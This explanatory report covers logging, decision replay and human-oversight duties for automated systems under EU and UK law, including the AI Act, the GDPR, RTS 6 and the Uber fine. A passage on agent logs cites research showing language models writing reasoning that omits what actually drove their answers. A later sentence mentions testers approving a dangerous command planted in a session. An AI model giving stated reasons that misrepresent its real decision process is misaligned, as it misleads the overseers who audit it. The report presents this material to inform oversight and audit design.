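With a complete log, engineers can replay a decision by loading the stored version of the model, giving it the stored input, and checking that it produces the recorded score. If the scores match, the log probably contains everything that determined the score. RTS 6 also requires trading firms to have surveillance software that can replay past orders, mainly to detect market abuse.

Engineers can also use logged scores to test a different threshold. Suppose the example platform used a threshold of 0.09 yesterday and removed 94,750 posts. By counting the scores above 0.50, staff can find that a threshold of 0.50 would have removed only 47,450. The scores don't show how many of the other 47,300 removals were mistakes, but experts could judge a random sample. If they checked 500 and found 420 innocent posts, about 84% of those 47,300 removals were mistakes, give or take three percentage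 points. Testing a lower threshold this way is possible only if the platform also logged the scores of the posts it left up.

Replays often fail to match the original decision. If the classifier looked up the number of user reports in a live database, a replay will use today's number unless the log contains the old one. If engineers overwrote the model when they retrained it, they can't rerun the version that made the decision.

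The arithmetic can also vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the last digit. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics chip may add the same numbers in a different order when it is handling more requests at once. For a classifier, this can change the decision only when a score is almost exactly at the threshold.

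Language models are more sensitive, because each word depends on the words before it. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. When they rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. Their version was slower, so many owners will prefer to store the original answer and accept that they may not be able to reproduce it.

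Replaying a market is harder still, because other traders would have reacted to a different decision. An engineer can remove one firm's orders from the log, but the remaining orders still reflect how other traders reacted to the removed ones.

### What happened and why

This limitation helps explain why people still disagree about the Flash Crash. In their 2010 report, the regulators' staff gave a central role to one fund's selling program. The futures exchange CME objected that the fund's sales were less than a tenth of the trading in those futures during the period, and that the fund made more than half of them while prices were rising again. Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, who had access to the account behind each futures trade, concluded in 2017 that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) focused instead on the price link that traders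 normally maintain between the futures and a fund that tracks the same index. This link broke down shortly before prices collapsed.

In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the futures market, including on the day of the crash. He had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, to make other traders think that prices were about to fall. The 2010 report doesn't mention him. His guilty plea in 2016 didn't establish that he caused the crash, and Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), who examined the order messages, thought it highly unlikely that he did. Like the 2010 report, they blamed the large sale and the way the fund carried it out in a market that was already fragile.

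These researchers broadly agree on who sold what and when. They disagree about what would have happened without the fund, Sarao or the high-frequency traders, and no log can record that. But better records can rule out some explanations, such as one that blames the fall on a sale that began after it. Keeping records longer also helps, because the charges against Sarao came almost five years after the crash. If a three-year limit like the CAT's had applied to the futures records, the evidence could have been destroyed by then.

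The cause of a single classifier score is easier to investigate, because investigators can rerun the classifier with one change to the input. If a post scores 0.62 with its caption and 0.20 without it, the caption made the difference. This test doesn't show why the classifier learned to treat such captions as suspicious, or whether it should. ESMA expects trading firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and even a perfect log of inputs and orders wouldn't be enough to do that.

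An AI agent's log often includes reasons the model wrote before it acted, but these aren't a reliable record of why it acted. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on new questions, yet their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. An investigator should treat such reasons as hypotheses and test them by changing the input to see whether the decision changes.

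### Tamper-evident logs

A company that made a costly mistake has a motive to change its log. It can make changes detectable with a hash, a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

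hash of entry t = H(entry t, hash of entry t − 1)

These hashes are shortened and made up.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Post 5081 removed, score 0.62 | 0000 | a1f3 |
| 2 | Threshold lowered to 0.09 | a1f3 | 7c20 |
| 3 | Post 5082 removed, score 0.11 | 7c20 | e98b |

If somebody later changes entry 2 to hide the new threshold, its hash will no longer match the 7c20 stored in entry 3. Deleting or moving entry 2 also causes a mismatch.

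An insider who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash. The company can guard against this by regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator or auditor, since rewriting the chain would change that hash. The outsider doesn't need to see the log, so this works even when the entries are confidential. An insider can still rewrite entries made since the last handover, so a company with a fast system should hand over the hash often.

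An auditor may have to recalculate millions of hashes to verify one old entry in a chain. Large logs therefore often arrange their hashes in a tree, where each hash covers the two below it. The auditor then needs only about 24 hashes to check that a particular entry is in a log of 10 million.

Neither method can detect an entry that was false from the start, or a decision that the system never logged. An auditor can look for missing decisions by comparing the log with records somebody else keeps, such as the exchange's list of orders received.

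### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

Remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, is the only use for which the Act lists what logs must contain. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list omits the score, the threshold and the model version, and nobody can replay a match without them. It also omits faces that produced no match, so an auditor couldn't use a log containing only the listed items to look for people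 the system had missed. A provider may still have to record some of the omitted items under the general logging duty.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws can require a different period, and both articles require the period to suit the system's purpose. A rejected job applicant may take longer than six months to learn that software was involved and find a lawyer, so a recruiter that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to explain or defend its decision.

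These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the digital omnibus postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

Standards are meant to supply the technical details. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. A provider that follows a European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act, but only after the Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal. Without a cited standard, each provider has to decide which events are relevant and justify its choice.

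The Act's logging duties don't cover most of the fastest decision systems. ESMA notes that AI-based algorithmic trading isn't currently on the high-risk list, which the Commission reviews every year. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list either. Trading firms must still keep records under RTS 6, and platforms must file statements about their removals in the DSA Transparency Database. Those statements let outsiders count a platform's removals, but they omit the score, threshold and model version needed to reconstruct each decision.

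## Laws that can be met by supervising the system

Some laws regulate how people supervise an automated system without requiring anyone to examine each decision. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading and German law on automated tax assessment both work this way. The EU's AI Act mostly does too, though one phrase in it is open to interpretation.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act sets the human oversight requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (paragraph 1). Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements (paragraph 2). The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy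 and context, and the provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out (paragraph 3).

Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". System-level oversight can supply most of it.

| Overseers must be able to | A system-level way to provide it |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies | Test results, control charts and alerts |
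| (b) Stay aware that they may trust its output too much | Training and planted errors |
| (c) Interpret its output correctly | Calibrated scores |
| (d) Decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | Disputed |
| (e) Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | A kill switch and a fallback |

The words "safe state" in (e) matter for fast systems. For example, switching off a relay that protects a power line leaves the line unprotected, so its owner would need another relay to take over.

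Article 14 is addressed to providers, and the Act does not directly require deployers to oversee the system. Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, criticises this gap in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*. Deployers must, however, follow the provider's instructions, which have to describe the oversight measures, and must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. He reasonably concludes that these provisions together create a duty to oversee. But the provider's choice of measures then largely determines what the deployer has to do.

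### "In any particular situation"

On one reading, paragraph 4(d) requires only that overseers be able to disregard or override an output. The provider builds in the means, and overseers use them when an alert or a complaint gives them a reason to. The wording supports this reading, because paragraph 4 requires that overseers "are enabled" to do these things, which does not oblige them to act every time. Paragraph 5 supports it too. For remote biometric identification, it generally forbids any action until two people have confirmed the match. If paragraph 4(d) already required a person to check every output, paragraph 5 would only need to add a second person.

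On the other reading, the power means little unless somebody looks at each case, because nobody can decide against using the system in a situation they haven't noticed. Wojdyło's In Principle gives the example of software that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it catches misbehaving. A removed student has lost the exam, so reversing the decision afterwards is too late. He concludes that a person must examine each irreversible output before it takes effect. For reversible outputs, he would accept later review of selected cases, such as contested ones, and recommends periodic checks of others.

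The exam example is persuasive partly because reviewing the flagged cases takes little time. If the software flagged 1% of 5,000 students during a three-hour exam and each case took five minutes, two reviewers could review all 50 cases while the students kept writing.

The argument is weaker for a relay that uses machine learning to trip a power line. Nobody can undo the trip for customers who have already lost power, so Wojdyło's rule would require a person to approve it first, and by then the fault could have wrecked the equipment. He acknowledges that such review may be very difficult for critical infrastructure and that some systems may have to become less efficient to comply. But delaying a relay would reduce safety, which oversight is supposed to protect under paragraph 2.

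A person can also decide in advance how to handle a kind of situation. Grid engineers already do this when they choose the conditions in which a scheme that disconnects generators is active. An operator who switches a machine-learning relay to fixed settings before a storm has decided not to use the AI in a particular situation, without seeing any individual trip. For decisions that can't wait, this seems the most sensible way to comply with paragraph 4(d), but courts have not yet ruled on it.

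### Guidance and draft standards

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements for those systems to later guidelines. The draft guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

The advice of Spain's AI agency is closer to the case-review reading. For high-risk uses, AESIA (2025) usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. It doesn't particularly recommend review after the event, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. But its guide isn't binding either, and the agency concedes that high volumes often make it impossible to review every action.

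In one of AESIA's two worked examples, an official can easily check an award from a public aid system before the family receives the money. In the other, a doctor approves each dose from a smart insulin pump. Commercial automated pumps adjust insulin delivery about every five minutes, or up to 288 times a day. A doctor can set the pump's limits and review the patient's records, but can't approve every adjustment.

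Draft European standards leave more room for fast systems. The Spanish agency expected one standard, prEN 18229-1, to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, but the drafters have since split it. In May the European standards bodies circulated a draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers only logging. Human oversight is now in Part 3. The German standards institute released that draft in August as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October.

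DIN's published contents list for Part 3 has clauses on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and on the time available to react. The drafters evidently expect some high-risk systems to act too fast for a person to intervene. The list divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. These general categories don't include approving every decision in advance, although biometric identification has a separate clause on human review.

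The final version of an AI standard could come quickly, because the standards bodies can temporarily skip the formal vote if the public enquiry has a positive outcome, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They would then address comments from the enquiry only in the next version, so the first version may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

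### Which systems the AI Act covers

Most of the fastest systems are outside Article 14.

| System | Does Article 14 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Trading algorithm | Not currently |
| Relay that follows fixed rules | No, because it isn't AI |
| Relay that uses machine learning to trip lines | Probably |
| Software that warns grid operators | Depends on its purpose |
| Ordinary moderation classifier | No |

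The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output. Many automated decision systems don't meet that definition, as the European Commission notes in its draft guidelines. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the definition doesn't cover a relay that trips whenever it measures less than 32 ohms, however fast it is. A neural network trained on recordings of faults is covered because it does infer.

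AI used to supply electricity is high-risk if it is a safety component. The European Union's digital omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the term "safety component". The provider must now intend the system to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, so software that only improves performance doesn't count. A machine-learning relay protects people and equipment from short circuits, so it would probably qualify.

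Monitoring software is harder to classify. The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* treat AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdowns. They exclude AI that detects anomalies for an operator to check, and AI that warns the control room of a likely outage. The Commission reasons that the warning is one of several precautions and the operator decides what to do.

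That reasoning doesn't separate the examples well, because an operator may also make the final decision about a shutdown. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the same draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't remove a system's high-risk status. A better test might be whether operators could keep the grid safe if the software failed without their noticing, as FirstEnergy's alarms did in 2003.

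The Digital Services Act also gives large platforms duties that apply to their content moderation system as a whole. They must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, take measures to reduce them and pay for independent audits. The same law does, however, require staff involvement when users complain. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the Commission also enforces the AI Act for AI built into the largest platforms, starting from those risk assessments and audits.

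Article 14, like the logging duties, will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's high-risk list, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The omnibus set these later dates because standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, older systems have to comply only if their design changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A private grid company could therefore keep an older machine-learning relay in service for decades without meeting Article 14.

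### How RTS 6 assigns responsibility

RTS 6, the EU regulation on algorithmic trading, is more specific than Article 14. It requires particular order limits, live monitoring and a kill function, and it lets a firm trade without anyone examining most of its orders.

It also assigns responsibility for those controls. The firm must set out clear lines of accountability and separate its trading desks from supporting functions. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. Compliance staff must understand in general terms how the algorithms work, and stay in contact with colleagues who know them in detail. ESMA stresses that a firm remains fully responsible for an algorithm it buys from a supplier. A regulator can therefore hold a firm responsible for a faulty order even if no one there chose to send it.

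The firm must review its algorithms, governance and continuity arrangements once a year and issue a validation report. The risk management function is primarily responsible for this, the internal audit function reviews the work if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. ESMA expects the firm to state whether it complies with each article of RTS 6 and give its reasons.

The firm also has to stress-test its systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. If its peak was 4,000 messages a second, it must show that its systems can process 8,000.

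These duties haven't made every firm's controls reliable. RTS 6 had applied for six years when ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls in 2024, after Citigroup's crash. They found that most firms had built order limits into their trading and risk management, but practices often differed and weren't always robust.

### Random selection in German tax law

German tax offices can assess a return without an official reading it. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code allows fully automated assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, such as a comment the taxpayer has written in a designated text field. Section 88(5) governs the software that decides which returns need an official. Its minimum conditions are that:

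- the software selects a sufficient number of cases at random for officials to examine fully;
- officials examine the cases it flags;
- officials can choose other cases for full examination themselves;
- the authorities regularly review whether the system achieves its aims.

The random cases can reveal errors in returns that the software did not flag. Suppose an office receives 100,000 returns, and its software flags 30,000 and assesses the other 70,000 automatically. If officials examine 1,000 of those 70,000 at random and find 40 wrong, about 4% of the automated assessments are probably wrong, or about 2,800, give or take 850. Random selection also prevents taxpayers from escaping examination just by learning what the software flags.

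As in any sampling audit, officials correct only the errors they find. The Code doesn't define a "sufficient number", so an office could examine too few returns to get a useful estimate. Section 88(5) also forbids the authorities to publish details of the system if that could endanger equal and lawful taxation. This secrecy makes the software harder to game, but it also keeps outsiders from easily judging whether the sample is large enough.

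### Compliance on paper

A company could meet many oversight duties mainly by producing documents. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a possible checklist for Article 14. An auditor would confirm that the system has a stop button and that overseers have been trained and warned that they may trust the system too much. A company could satisfy this checklist even if its overseers would miss most faults. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement might pass, and the company could defend it afterwards as the best one possible.

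There is good evidence that the power to intervene isn't enough. Citigroup's hard blocks, warnings and independent monitoring team didn't prevent the mistaken sale of May 2022, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command planted in their session.

A regulator could instead require proof that oversight works. Langer and colleagues suggest studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set time, to measure how many errors they detect and whether they correct them properly. The Spanish agency proposes a "forced error" mode in which the system makes deliberate mistakes during testing and training. The draft standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

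Even a small test can be informative. If overseers catch all of 29 planted faults, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of similar faults under the same conditions. If their true catch rate were below 90%, they would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 29.

AESIA would allow planted errors only in test environments, because in live use they could cause real ones. But staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual. Langer and colleagues add that such studies need specialists, that their results may not apply to other workplaces, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them. A test also can't establish whether overseers catch unfair decisions when people disagree about what counts as fair.

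One suggestion is to begin with a checklist and add tests when its results aren't clear enough. That would save small businesses some money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. A regulator should require tests for a system that can do serious damage within minutes, even if it passes the checklist.

Regulators can also measure results directly by having independent reviewers audit a random sample of decisions. The audit would reveal a company's true error rate, which a better manual alone wouldn't lower. This works for tax assessments and removed posts, where errors are common enough to count. Trading firms and grid owners also need drills and stress tests, because audits are a poor way to measure the risk of rare disasters.

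Written rules are still useful because investigators can compare them with the records, as the PRA did with the unapproved changes to one of Citigroup's limits. But regulators didn't fine the bank until two years after the crash.

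## Laws that require a person in the individual decision

Data protection law in the EU and Britain has special rules for solely automated decisions, which are decisions about a person made without meaningful human involvement. The rules apply only if the decision has a legal effect on the person, such as the loss of a benefit, or a similarly significant one, such as the refusal of a loan. They generally don't cover relays and trading algorithms, because these don't make decisions about particular people, but they sometimes cover moderation classifiers. In 2024 an Amsterdam court treated X's automatic restriction of a user's account as a solely automated decision with a significant effect, because the user relied on the account for his work.

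### The UK regulator's draft guidance

In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on what counts as meaningful involvement. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should assess the decision, be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to change it. They should also understand how the system works and where it fails, and consider the relevant data. These criteria apply to every decision about a person.

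According to the ICO, the person must act before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still change. The ICO considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient because they leave some decisions unchecked. It doesn't count designing or building the system either, because that happens long before any decision about a real person.

This table applies the ICO's criteria to the main forms of oversight.

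| Form of oversight | Is it meaningful involvement in the decision? |
|---|---|
| Staff test the classifier and choose the threshold | No |
| Reviewers decide the cases in a review band | Yes for those cases, no for the rest |
| Experts audit a random sample afterwards | No |
| Staff watch control charts and can stop the system | No |
| A person looks at the case if someone objects | No, but the law requires it as a safeguard |
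| A person approves every case without reading it | No |

The ICO's objection to "ad hoc" checks also applies to a carefully planned random sample. A bank that reviewed a random tenth of its loan refusals in advance would have involved a person only in that tenth.

In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts the manager's role as meaningful involvement. In another example, it finds no meaningful involvement because a bank's software decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and nobody looks at the case unless the customer challenges the result.

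Some organisations probably make solely automated decisions without knowing it. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses reported making such decisions in 2024, and suggests that the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But the ICO's own research on recruitment found that many employers using automated hiring tools were likely making solely automated decisions, and that several didn't realise or acknowledge it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026).

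The guidance is still a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and Arnold & Porter expected a final version in the summer and a statutory code of practice in 2027. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator was also collecting evidence on AI agents for the code.

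(The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September with the same powers, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).)

### Rules that a person has already set

The draft has an exception that could matter greatly to operators of fast systems. If software only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, the ICO considers that the person made the decision. Its example is a business that decides which payment cards to accept and has software reject the others. *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, interprets this as putting such systems outside the rules altogether.

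A threshold is also a simple rule that a person has set. If that were enough to qualify for the exception, nearly every classifier would qualify for it too, because a person chooses the threshold. The ICO's other examples rule out this reading. In one, a lettings platform analyses a person's rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour, then allows or blocks a lease. The ICO treats this as a decision by the system because the outcome depends on an evaluation of personal information.

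The difference is what the software has to work out before it can apply the rule. Only the first of these four rules is real.

| Rule | What the software works out | Is the system deciding? |
|---|---|---|
| Reject certain payment cards | The type of card | No |
| Send a warning after five late arrivals | A count | Unclear |
| Suspend drivers with an average rating below 4.5 | An average of passengers' opinions | Probably |
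| Refuse a loan if the predicted chance of default is above 20% | A prediction learned from past borrowers | Yes |

The manager who chose the cards knew what would happen to every customer, whereas the manager who chose 20% knew roughly how many applicants the bank would refuse but not which ones, because the software had not yet assessed them. Someone who sets a moderation threshold likewise hasn't taken any of the individual decisions in the ICO's sense.

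The cases in the middle of the table are harder to classify. Counting late arrivals involves no prediction, and the employer has fixed the rule in advance, so the exception might cover an automatic warning for lateness. But the ICO lists fines and tax liabilities as examples of significant decisions, and software often calculates both from fixed rules. If the exception covered every fixed rule, many of those cases would be excluded. The final guidance needs to specify how much evaluation must be involved in applying a rule for the result to count as a decision.

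In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for lenders. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the score itself can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rules just by having a person choose the cutoff. British courts don't have to follow the ruling, though they may consider it.

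### When solely automated decisions are lawful

If a company supervises a system only as a whole, the system's decisions are solely automated, and the data protection rules on such decisions apply whenever the effects are significant. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version both allow these decisions under certain conditions, but their default rules are opposite.

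| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Forbidden, with exceptions | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Permitted grounds | A contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents | Most lawful grounds for using personal data |
| Health, ethnicity and other sensitive data | Needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest plus a contract or legal authority |
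| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, a way to contest the decision | The same, plus information about the decision |

(EU law also requires companies to inform people, but in other articles. When a national law authorises the decision, that law has to supply the safeguards.)

The UK had the same Article 22 as the EU until its current rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Article 22D of the new rules lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which cases do or don't count as meaningful human involvement. In principle, a government could use this power to declare that some form of system-level oversight is enough.

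In the EU, a high volume of decisions can help a company qualify for the contract exception. In guidelines last revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities gave the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applicants for one job, and accepted that automatic sifting may be necessary to produce a shortlist. They read "necessary" narrowly, though, so an employer with 50 applicants could not rely on the same argument.

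Human intervention on request takes much less staff time than review of every case. Suppose a lender's software refuses 300,000 applications a year, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every refusal in advance would take 100,000 hours, or about 59 full-time employees who each work 1,700 hours a year. If 5% of refused applicants ask for a person to review the decision, three employees can do the work.

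Fewer reviewers are needed partly because people do not know they have a right to human intervention. The Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five residents were unaware of it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). A lender that mentions the option only in small print will need fewer reviewers than one that puts it in the refusal letter.

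The system's owner also has to work out which decisions are significant. The same action can be trivial for one person and serious for another, as when a bank freezes an account. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to all such decisions unless they can confidently tell the serious cases from the trivial ones. A platform that removes millions of posts usually can't tell which posts someone's income depends on, so following this advice would mean offering human intervention very widely.

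### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making solely automated decisions about drivers and not telling them enough about those decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or customer ratings that were too low. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently.

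In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the Uber case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention." Drivers could earn nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked, so the effect on them was clearly significant. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

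Uber has appealed. It disputes the finding about permanent deactivations, which it says it never automated, and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million* reports that the suspected fraud included taking needless detours to raise fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them. A platform has reason to stop such conduct quickly, but it could withhold the disputed fares and leave the account open until a person had looked at the evidence, which would limit the harm that waiting does to the platform and the driver.

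The authority objected because it found that nobody had assessed the drivers' cases, and proof that Uber's software had a low error rate across all drivers would not change that finding.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, in the same package as the amendments that later postponed parts of the AI Act. The new text would list the conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

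A lender with staff who could assess applications may currently struggle to show that automation is necessary for a loan contract. Under the proposal, having those staff would no longer matter. According to PPC Land, the analysis in the Uber case would have been different under this text. That is probably true of the automated decisions, although Uber would still have had to inform the drivers and give them a way to reach a person.

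The proposal isn't law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and now have to negotiate with the European Parliament. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament have tabled to the planned GDPR changes. *Digitaler Omnibus*, the German news site netzpolitik.org's page on the reform, still described the changes as planned on 17 November. It also reports a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree.

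### Reviewing every match

Some laws go further than Article 22 and require a person to check every match that a system produces, whether or not anyone asks.

Airlines flying into or out of the EU must send passenger data, such as names, itineraries and payment details, to a special police unit in the country concerned. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and preset criteria. A 2016 EU directive requires a person to review each match individually before the unit passes it on to the authorities that may act on it.

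In June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld this directive in case C-817/19, but only by interpreting it strictly. The Court said reviewers need clear and objective criteria, and units must keep records of the reviews so that others can check whether the reviews were lawful. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

The Court had good reason to insist on this. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers rejected at least five of every six people the software identified. Without the reviews, the police would have received all the names.

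The Court also barred self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weightings without human intervention. It reasoned that a reviewer can't properly check a match without being able to find out why the program produced it. This goes beyond requiring a person in each decision, because the software must also be something that person can examine.

People can review every match because matches are a small share of passengers. In its 2020 report on the directive, the European Commission put the share at 0.59% in 2019. If each review took 15 minutes, reviewing the 5,900 matches per million passengers would take about 184 eight-hour shifts, and reviewing all million passengers would take more than 31,000.

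Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act forbids organisations that use remote biometric identification systems from acting on an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones. If they err independently, both confirm only 1% of the false matches, but at least one rejects about 10% of the correct ones. Two checkers therefore protect innocent people better than one does, but miss more correct matches. The protection is weaker in practice because two strangers who look alike may well fool both checkers. It is weaker still if the second checker can see that the first has confirmed the match.

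The biggest gap in the two-person rule, as published by the European Commission, is an exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. Police forces are among the most likely users of such systems, so national parliaments will largely determine how much the rule achieves. Disproportionate delay would be a weak reason for an exemption where alerts are as rare as they have been in London.

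Neither rule gives a person any role when the system finds no match, so the police still have to test the whole system to estimate how often it misses someone.

### Staff at the complaint stage

The Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts automatically but requires human involvement when a user complains. Under Article 20, users can complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Small companies are generally exempt.

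Users can also complain when a platform leaves up a post they reported, so a person reviews some of the violations the platform missed.

"Supervision" might mean that staff decide each complaint, or that software drafts the answers and staff oversee the process. The second reading is hard to reconcile with the ban on solely automated decisions if staff never see most of the complaints. A recital to the DSA also refers to human review. The safer reading is that somebody must look at each complaint, even if software has sorted it and suggested an answer.

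Facebook received roughly 12,400 complaints a day about ordinary posts in the first half of 2025. If each took a person five minutes, they would fill about 130 eight-hour shifts a day, which is a large but manageable amount of work.

A platform that follows Article 20(6) can still breach the GDPR. If it closes the account of someone who earns a living there, Article 22 of the GDPR may also apply. The platform would then need one of the three permitted grounds for the original decision, as well as a person to hear the complaint.

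### Fewer errors or a hearing

Many system owners would like a good audit to count as human involvement. The argument for this can be set out in three premises:

1. The purpose of requiring a person is to reduce wrong decisions.
2. Audits, and the repairs they lead to, reduce wrong decisions more than hurried review of every case.
3. An arrangement that serves the purpose of a rule better than the rule itself should satisfy it.

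If all three are true, a company with good audits should not also have to put a person in each decision.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers several possible reasons for such a right, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part in decisions and receiving reasons for them. He concludes that none of them justifies the right in general, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

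*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, supports part of the second premise. Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect, so the policies can make a faulty system look legitimate. He wants public bodies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that the planned oversight works. He doesn't conclude that audits should count as human involvement.

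Hurried review can leave almost as many errors as it was meant to correct. Suppose 15,000 of the lender's 300,000 refusals, or 5%, are wrong. Hurried reviewers reverse a fifth of the wrong refusals, or 3,000, but also 1% of the right ones, or 2,850. The lender has paid for 300,000 reviews and still makes 14,850 wrong decisions. An audit of 3,000 refusals would find about 150 errors. If 60 of those came from one faulty data feed, repairing it would prevent about 6,000 errors a year.

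The second premise is true in this example because the review is bad and many of the errors share a cause. In the air passenger reviews, by contrast, reviewers had few enough cases to examine each one, and by the Court's figures they corrected most of what the software produced. The premise therefore holds only for some systems, and a company should measure both alternatives before relying on it.

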